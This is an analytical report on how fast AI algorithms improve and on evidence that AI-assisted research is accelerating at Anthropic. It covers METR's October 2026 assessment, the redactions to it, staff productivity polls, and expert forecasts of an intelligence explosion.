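| Scher, 2025, overall guess | 20 times | 2–200 | 1.5 years |
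| Ho's own best guess | 10 times | 2–50 | 2 years |

A capability that now needs a site with 100,000 chips would come within reach of a site with 1,000 in about four years at the slowest of these central rates, and in a year and a half at the fastest. The difference matters a great deal to a government that relies on large sites being visible.

Estimates vary partly because researchers have few data points. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models reach the top scores on benchmarks too quickly for long comparisons. GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to an implausible yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

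Some studies also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill showed that without this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's estimates. The studies differ in scope too, since Ho's 2024 paper covers only initial training, while the later ones include some of the gains from further training.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, distorts the figures further. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with about 3 per cent of the training compute. If researchers leave out the compute needed to train the large model, the method looks more than thirty times as efficient.

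### Taking the gains apart

Ho raises a puzzle about the higher estimates. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, they should have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where the gains came from. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most changes made little difference. A newer activation function, part of the arithmetic inside each layer, made training about 17 per cent more efficient. Newer schedules for adjusting the size of training steps saved less than 5 per cent. The largest gains were a little under twofold.

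The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four components suggested that a modern transformer should be 3.4 times as efficient as one built to the 2017 design. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four changes at once, they found that the modern design was only 1.3 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Combining the gains reported for individual inventions can therefore greatly overstate their total effect.

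Before transformers, the leading language models used LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. A transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage at once. In the smallest tests, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM. At a higher level of performance, which took more compute, it was 26 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to runs of 2 × 10²³ FLOP and combined it with results from other studies.

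| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 846 times | 68% |
| A better balance between model size and data (2022) | About 10 times | 23% |
| Everything else they measured | About 2.5 times | 9% |
| Total | 21,400 times | 100% |

The shares in the table use logarithms because the gains multiply. The change in the second row, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, corrected developers' mistake of making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Tadepalli gives it as an example of an easy gain that can be made only once.

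These figures, from the November 2025 version of the paper, suggest that two ideas account for about nine-tenths of the measured gain. That supports Yudkowsky less than it first seems to, because the 846-fold gain compares today's models with LSTMs that nobody would train at that scale. Most of that gain appeared gradually, as companies bought more chips and so got more out of a design they already had. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an unchanged type of model, trained with more compute each year, would seem to improve by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers. So a few ideas can explain most of the progress without having caused a sudden jump.

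The 846-fold figure is also uncertain. The experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune large transformers but hardly any time on large LSTMs. With similar effort, LSTMs might do better. For the years 2012 to 2023, the method accounts for a 6,930-fold gain, about a third of Ho's 22,000-fold figure. Better data and smaller inventions may explain the rest.

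Data may matter more than a few ideas. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that what people call algorithmic progress is largely better training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, tested this by training small models on different combinations of model design and text. It used a typical public design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, far less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains.

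These results may not carry over to frontier models. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits especially from carefully chosen text. Many design changes were also meant to keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that a small test can't show. But to the extent that data explains the gains, the history looks more like Hanson's account. Choosing good text takes a lot of patient filtering and testing, and the text collections in the experiment are free to download.

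Accounts from inside the industry describe a mix of large and small improvements. Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds ways to make training more efficient, often by about 1.2 times, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. One tenfold gain equals about 13 gains of 1.2 times compounded. He guessed that all these improvements together made training about four times more efficient each year.

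In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that figure. He thinks changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, have added less than a tenfold gain in total. He suspects that Amodei counts some engineering work twice, for example when programmers recover efficiency they lost by moving to a larger cluster. Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows the subject as well as almost anyone.

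Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving might be the product of a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. He didn't measure these factors but chose them to show that his account could fit. Leaving out hardware, the saving is about 100-fold in seven years, or a little less than twofold a year.

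Byrnes thinks this history supports a sudden takeoff. If developers come close to the best version of a method soon after finding it, a new method would not need years of refinement before it became dangerous. The evidence for this is weak, because transformers needed years of growth in computing power before they were useful to most people. Byrnes answers that his predicted method would avoid that delay because it would need little computing power or data. His case therefore depends on a method unlike those behind today's models.

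### An idea that needs a large cluster

Ho estimates that the transformer had a 6.3-fold advantage at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at about 3 × 10¹⁶. Between those points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. Suppose someone now finds an idea whose benefit grows at the same rate but that makes no difference at 10¹⁷ FLOP. The table shows its benefit in larger runs, using the H100 chips and speed assumed earlier.

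| Training run | Hardware and time | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | One chip, 4 minutes | None |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | One chip, 7 hours | 7 times |
| 10²¹ FLOP | One chip, 1 month | 47 times |
| 10²³ FLOP | 100 chips, 1 month | 320 times |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 chips, 10 months | 15,000 times |

A group with 100 chips could discover this idea and see from a few small runs that it improves with scale. In a month, it could train a model as good as one that took 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method. But a large company using the old method for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would still be about 30 times ahead in effective compute, down from 10,000 times before the discovery.

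If the company then learned of the idea, it would gain 15,000-fold and be about 470,000 times ahead. The group would be worse off than if it had found nothing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing beyond the point where a developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, a small group's best option would be to sell its idea or join a company.

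To overtake a frontier developer, the group with 100 chips would need an idea that gives a gain of more than 10,000-fold at that scale. No idea so far has come close. At the smallest scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the combined gain from an LSTM to a modern transformer was 6.3 times. This is the best historical evidence against the small-team scenario, although it covers only one family of methods and we can infer little from it about the kind of discovery Byrnes has in mind.

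Small tests can also mislead in the other direction. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2, though it became very valuable for stronger ones. A small group can partly avoid this problem by starting from an open-weight model, so it benefits more from ideas that improve a finished model than from ideas for training one from scratch.

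### How long a lead lasts

The transformer came from the kind of small team that Yudkowsky had in mind, though inside a large company. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) had eight authors, and its larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, which is less computation than one H100 now does in a day. Google published the method, and a year later OpenAI used it for its first GPT model. After ChatGPT came out, Google had to catch up with a product based on its own invention.

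Reasoning training is a better test of secrecy. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Google and the Chinese company Alibaba had released early reasoning models by the end of 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests. DeepSeek published its method and the model's parameters, after which anyone with enough chips could try the same approach.

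DeepSeek had a sizeable team, and its paper on R1 lists well over a hundred authors. It built the model on DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took about two months on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Its earlier experiments probably used much more computing than that. Still, a site with 2,000 chips draws only a few megawatts, which is below the size at which Clymer's satellite classifier began to recognise data centres. A competitor could therefore match one of the most important recent advances with a final run that outsiders might not have seen.

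Ho finds the speed of this catch-up less surprising if methods improve several-fold each year, especially if DeepSeek trained on outputs from other companies' models. How much this distillation contributed remains disputed, and a competitor can distil only a model it can use. The existence of o1 also helped, because every other laboratory could see from its scores that the approach worked and was worth the effort.

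The four-month gap is also counted from o1's release rather than from the discovery behind it. In November 2023, news reports described a secret OpenAI project on reasoning called Q*. If that project led to o1, OpenAI was at least 14 months ahead of R1, and for part of that time outsiders had only rumours of the project. A company that kept both the method and the model secret could stay ahead for longer, since its competitors would have nothing to copy and little reason to think copying was possible.

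The lag between open-weight and closed models is another measure of how quickly others catch up. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed models on its capability index. A year earlier, using different measures, it had put the gap at about a year. Developers may tune open models to do well on public tests, so the gap in practical work could be larger. The estimate also compares only released models. If a company had used its best model internally for six months before releasing it, an open-weight model that caught up three months after the release would be nine months behind.

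Short leads make it harder for one group to dominate, but they also leave less time to respond. Suppose a dangerous ability appeared in one company's model and, three months later, in a model anyone could download for free. Governments that needed six months to act would then have to deal with anyone who had kept a copy.

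## Evidence from inside companies that AI research is speeding up

A company can tell that its research is speeding up months before anyone else can, because it has test scores for unreleased models and records of how much of the work AI did. Until late 2026, outsiders knew only what companies chose to publish about this. Then Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, access to much of its internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

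### What METR examined and found

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR's summary, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists data on scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods over time, training compute, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents, as well as internal documents about research that AI did by itself. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

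METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and members of its team disagreed.

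### Whether the trend really changed

The result depends partly on how METR analysed the scores. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

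The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. The new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. If Anthropic was progressing unusually slowly in the earlier period and its normal rate was closer to 20, the new trend would be only 1.45 times as fast as normal. METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Naam similarly thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with other companies.

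The figure of 29 points comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post that includes several redrawn versions of METR's graph. Part of the change may also have been a one-off jump. A jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the scores quite well too, and most of the acceleration would remain in that case. METR argues that a jump alone doesn't explain the change, because the later models kept improving faster than the old trend.

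All these figures concern what METR calls well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate real improvement, because it measures work that is easy to check. But the index could also understate it, because many of Anthropic's tests are nearing their maximum scores, which makes further gains harder to see.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

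METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would contribute 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and everything else 0.18. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.18 times the old rate. On these figures, AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18). The table repeats this calculation for the ends of METR's range.

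| Overall rate, compared with before | Rate without AI's help | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

So an overall doubling doesn't mean that AI has doubled the pace. The calculation is rough, because the 80 per cent applies to October 2026 and the 1.9 to the whole year. It also assumes that progress without AI would have been at least as fast as before. If ideas were getting harder to find, that progress might have slowed, and AI's contribution would then be larger than the table shows.

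The evidence for the 80 per cent comes mostly from ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a burst of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. That argument works well against any single event, but less well against steady growth in staff, data or experiments, which could keep progress fast as long as the company kept paying for it.

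According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. The explanations based on inputs and on AI also overlap, because a company that spends more on running AI agents is buying more AI research labour.

The acceleration is more remarkable because training compute kept growing at roughly its old pace, so something else had to provide all the extra progress. If compute had been responsible for half the old rate, for example, better methods and data would have to contribute 2.8 times as much as before to bring the total to 1.9 times the old rate. METR said it would have found a marked acceleration surprising for this reason, in a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces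 in German translation.

METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. But if the attribution to AI is right, it is evidence against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, under which extra AI labour achieves almost nothing without more chips for large experiments.

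AI speeds up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic has therefore not reached the full automation that Eth and Davidson assume in their model.

### How the estimate rose as outsiders saw more

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. Whether those steps should already be in place therefore depends on whether the true speedup is just below or just above twofold, and for most of the year only Anthropic could judge that.

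| Date in 2026 | Source | Anthropic's pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just under twice as fast, and plausibly more |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Autumn | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times as fast |
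| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times as fast |
| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for investors | Threshold met, based on expected future models |

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. Opus 5.5's figure was a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the higher estimate in August.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, but the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it.

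In August Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

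In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The estimates in the public and private versions differed little, but a reader of the public version would have thought the question was settled.

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. Their scores make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single step and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could have argued this.

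Their lead over public models was sometimes small. dprkay observes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 scored only about 1.6 or 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, equivalent to three weeks of progress on the new trend. Longer delays also happen. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

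If the trend changed in October 2025, outsiders waited 13 months for an independent measurement of it, so L was more than a year even though everyone knew who the developer was and the company eventually invited evaluators in. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a change of slope is hard to distinguish from chance until several more models have appeared.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even with all the evidence, researchers at both METR and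 Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a training method, but a weaker one to withhold a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues most wanted from companies. A rival can't copy a method just by knowing how fast it improves results, though the rival might learn that the method is worth looking for. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report.

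McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", but it does not appear to have done so by early December. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that Anthropic had given investors its conclusion in a prospectus amendment dated 10 November. There the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, not the direction of the company's research. Anthropic also declared the threshold met before a released model had clearly crossed it, which is some evidence that it was not simply delaying the decision.

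### Other figures from inside the companies

Companies have published several other measurements of how much AI contributes to their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and Tom's Hardware both give the company's figures on code, which Tom's Hardware points out are self-reported and unaudited. A September 2026 Anthropic post about measuring the pace of AI development gives the share of research that Claude leads. The Indian Express reports the staff polls, and Naam reports the lengths of tasks at OpenAI and Google.

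| Measurement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude leads under human supervision | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 2021–2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
| Claude's success on the hardest, least specified coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
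| Speed-up when Claude improves a piece of training code | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity with AI | About 6 times, with Mythos 5 | About 12 times, October 2026 |
| Task length that agents complete 80% of the time | – | About 16 minutes at OpenAI, 9 at Google |

The figures range from minutes of reliable work to a twelvefold gain in productivity because they measure different things. None directly measures how fast a company's models are improving.

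### Staff estimates and lines of code

The twelvefold figure came from informal polls in the company's Slack chat. Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and because speeding up one person's work is not the same as speeding up the company. A researcher who writes experiments twelve times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run them. Researchers also duplicate each other's work, so in the growth equation with λ at 0.6, twelve times as much research effort would make methods improve only about 4.4 times as fast.

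Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. If that claim were true, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood's author thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful. The twelvefold claim is even less plausible if read the same way.

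The change between the polls may be more informative than their level. Staff estimates doubled in a few months. If that took four months, the AECI rose by about 10 points over the same period, which implies that each point made staff about 7 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would sustain itself if each point raised productivity by 15 per cent, or by about 7 per cent if algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. The polls therefore imply that AI progress is close to sustaining itself only on that high estimate of algorithmic progress. Using the change between polls removes any exaggeration that was equal in both, but comparing it with the threshold assumes that Anthropic's index points are the same size as Epoch AI's.

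Randomised experiments would be more reliable than polls, but they have become hard to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe METR's difficulties in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. An earlier METR trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 per cent slower. When METR began a new trial in August 2025, many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefited most from AI, so the results likely understated its effect. Lower pay may also have changed who signed up. And when participants ran several AI agents at once, METR could not reliably measure how long each task took.

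Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment, but AI can produce a lot of unnecessary code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is almost certainly larger than the real gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with this argument, which assumes that code is no more verbose than before and just as useful per line.

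An example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose code and all other work are equally important, and a researcher's output is the square root of their product. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work would multiply output by 2.8. If the new code used twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code would be fourfold and output would double. If it used four times as many, output would rise by 41 per cent.

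The 52-fold speed-up of training code is impressive but narrow, because each new model is tested on the same kind of task, with a clear numerical target. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already optimised the programs they use for the company's largest training runs, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times as fast.

### What AI does by itself

Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring who does the research. But Anthropic rated the work with its own models, so a bias in how Claude judges Claude's work could affect the result. The index also counts work that people supervise. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. That is less than the 1.6 times implied by METR's estimates, so AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people lead.

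OpenAI has published more detail about how well its agents work alone. In September, according to Naam, it charted their monthly success rates from January to July on tasks of different lengths. An update in November revised the method and covered a longer period. Google DeepMind has released a similar chart for a single period.

Naam argues that such data contradict forecasts of runaway progress. He raises OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Even with this adjustment, estimates of METR's time horizons based on capability-index scores are 33 times as long as the tasks agents complete reliably at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google.

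Part of this gap comes from how testers count time. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave agents short by a factor of three or four. With horizons doubling every four months, that is seven or eight months of progress, compared with about 20 months without the correction.

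Naam's stronger objection is that the gap is growing, because the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents can reliably complete is increasing much more slowly than forecast. Progress looks faster at a lower standard of reliability, since the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Success rates will understate the agents' progress if researchers give them harder and vaguer work as the agents improve.

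Naam and METR can both be right, because they measure different things. An agent that reliably does only 16 minutes of work by itself can't run a research project, but it may save an engineer hours each day. Naam's data are good evidence that AI research is far from fully automated. They are weaker evidence against a doubling of speed at Anthropic, which Naam criticises for not publishing comparable figures.

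### Indicators that outsiders could follow

Outside tests are becoming less able to replace a company's own records. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR and reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Between them, METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues, and OpenAI point to several figures that companies could report regularly:

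- The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, with separate figures for initial training and later training. A faster gain would show that research had sped up even if no new model had come out.
- The prediction error of base models on a fixed text, which OpenAI already publishes.
- Index scores for the best internal model, with the date on which it finished training. Outsiders could then see both the trend and the delay before release.
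- Spending on AI agents that do research, compared with spending on staff.
- The share of technical advances that came mainly from AI, as judged by people who didn't build the system.
- The division of computing power between training, experiments and safety work.

Embedded evaluators with access to a company's computing records could help outsiders check promises to slow down. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, but exempts safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and that nobody outside can confirm that it has postponed its next training run. An embedded evaluator could check both. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

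## What experts expect

Companies keep most of the best evidence about research speed private, so outsiders depend partly on experts' judgement. People who study AI have often underestimated how fast it would progress, and several prominent forecasters revised their views sharply in November 2026.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116, and a 69-year gap seems long for adoption alone. Even when the definition stayed the same, rewording the question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year shift between surveys.

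Such dates are weak evidence of whether experts expect sudden acceleration. Someone who expects steady progress until 2047 would give the same date as someone who expects slow progress until 2045 and very rapid progress after that.

In a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) how likely automated AI research was to cause rapid acceleration, given various hypothetical test results. Conditional questions like these show in advance which results would change a forecaster's mind. But the median of eight specialists depends on the two middle answers, so the pilot was better suited to finding disagreements than to measuring what the profession believes.

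The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel regularly. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* finds that the two groups usually expect similar progress, and that where they differ, the experts expect more. For example, the median expert thought the world's largest data centres would have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The median superforecaster said 86, but the difference is not statistically significant.

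Accurate forecasts for one year don't show who is right about the next decade, because people can predict next year's test scores equally well and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. When Epoch AI checked forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

Even forecasters who take rapid progress seriously have sometimes been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative a month later. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These expectations make it less likely that METR reported a doubling because it set out to find one.

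### What researchers said in interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews about researchers' predictions and the reasons for them. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 with the 25 people who agreed, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

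Seventeen participants described roughly the same path. AI would become very good at programming, then handle parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects alone. They disagreed about whether known methods are enough to reach that last stage. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take what one participant called a "quantum leap" to overcome. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, given enough computing power to search through the many choices in training a model.

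Experts disagree about whether an acceleration would require a new breakthrough, and the answer affects who is likely to start one. If the necessary steps are already clear, the companies with the most chips and staff will probably complete them first, and outsiders already know who those companies are. A small group has a better chance if a breakthrough is needed.

AI company staff and academics both have reasons for their views besides the evidence. Company staff have watched earlier objections fail, and their managers encourage them to discuss self-improving AI. People who already believe in self-improving AI are also more likely to join these companies, which have investors to impress. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talking about an intelligence explosion can make a researcher look like a crackpot.

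Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds, and the most common answer was programming ability. One professor named 10,000 lines of correct code as a milestone. The doctoral student wanted to see AI propose a new kind of later training and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. An industry researcher would watch whether models learn to judge research ideas in areas they were not trained on.

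A researcher at a frontier company relied on METR's time horizons and was waiting for AI to reach a horizon of 40 hours, about five doublings away. At one doubling every four months, that would happen around spring 2027. But METR's current tests aren't reliable for tasks that long, so outsiders may not be able to tell when AI reaches that level.

Twenty of the 25 experts interviewed considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or circumstances. Those who expected secrecy gave commercial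 reasons similar to those of Stix and colleagues, and added that selling access ties up scarce chips. A start-up founder countered that developers have to raise about $20 billion a year and need to show investors growing revenue.

Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, but they were split over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. A forecasting researcher explained that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to capture.

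These counts can't be extrapolated to all AI researchers. Only 14 per cent of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 came through recommendations or contacts from a training programme in AI safety, which also funded the study. Claude sorted the transcripts into categories such as "clear path". The interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how many accept each one.

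### A joint paper by company scientists and academics

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an explosion is possible but uncertain. The 22 co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Their argument starts with the size of the workforce. If AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, the chips that a single frontier developer has now could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Even if efficiency kept improving only at its current pace, this automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

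Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9, they calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This result is sensitive to the assumptions. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months, the growth equation gives about two and a half years for the same tenfold rise with returns of 1.9, and nearly seven years with returns of 1.2.

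Chan and colleagues also discuss obstacles that the equation leaves out. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI research can partly avoid this problem because models can test a change and learn from whether it works. Biology may have to wait for slower, more expensive experiments. Developers could avoid some long training runs by improving an existing model instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much they could improve it that way.

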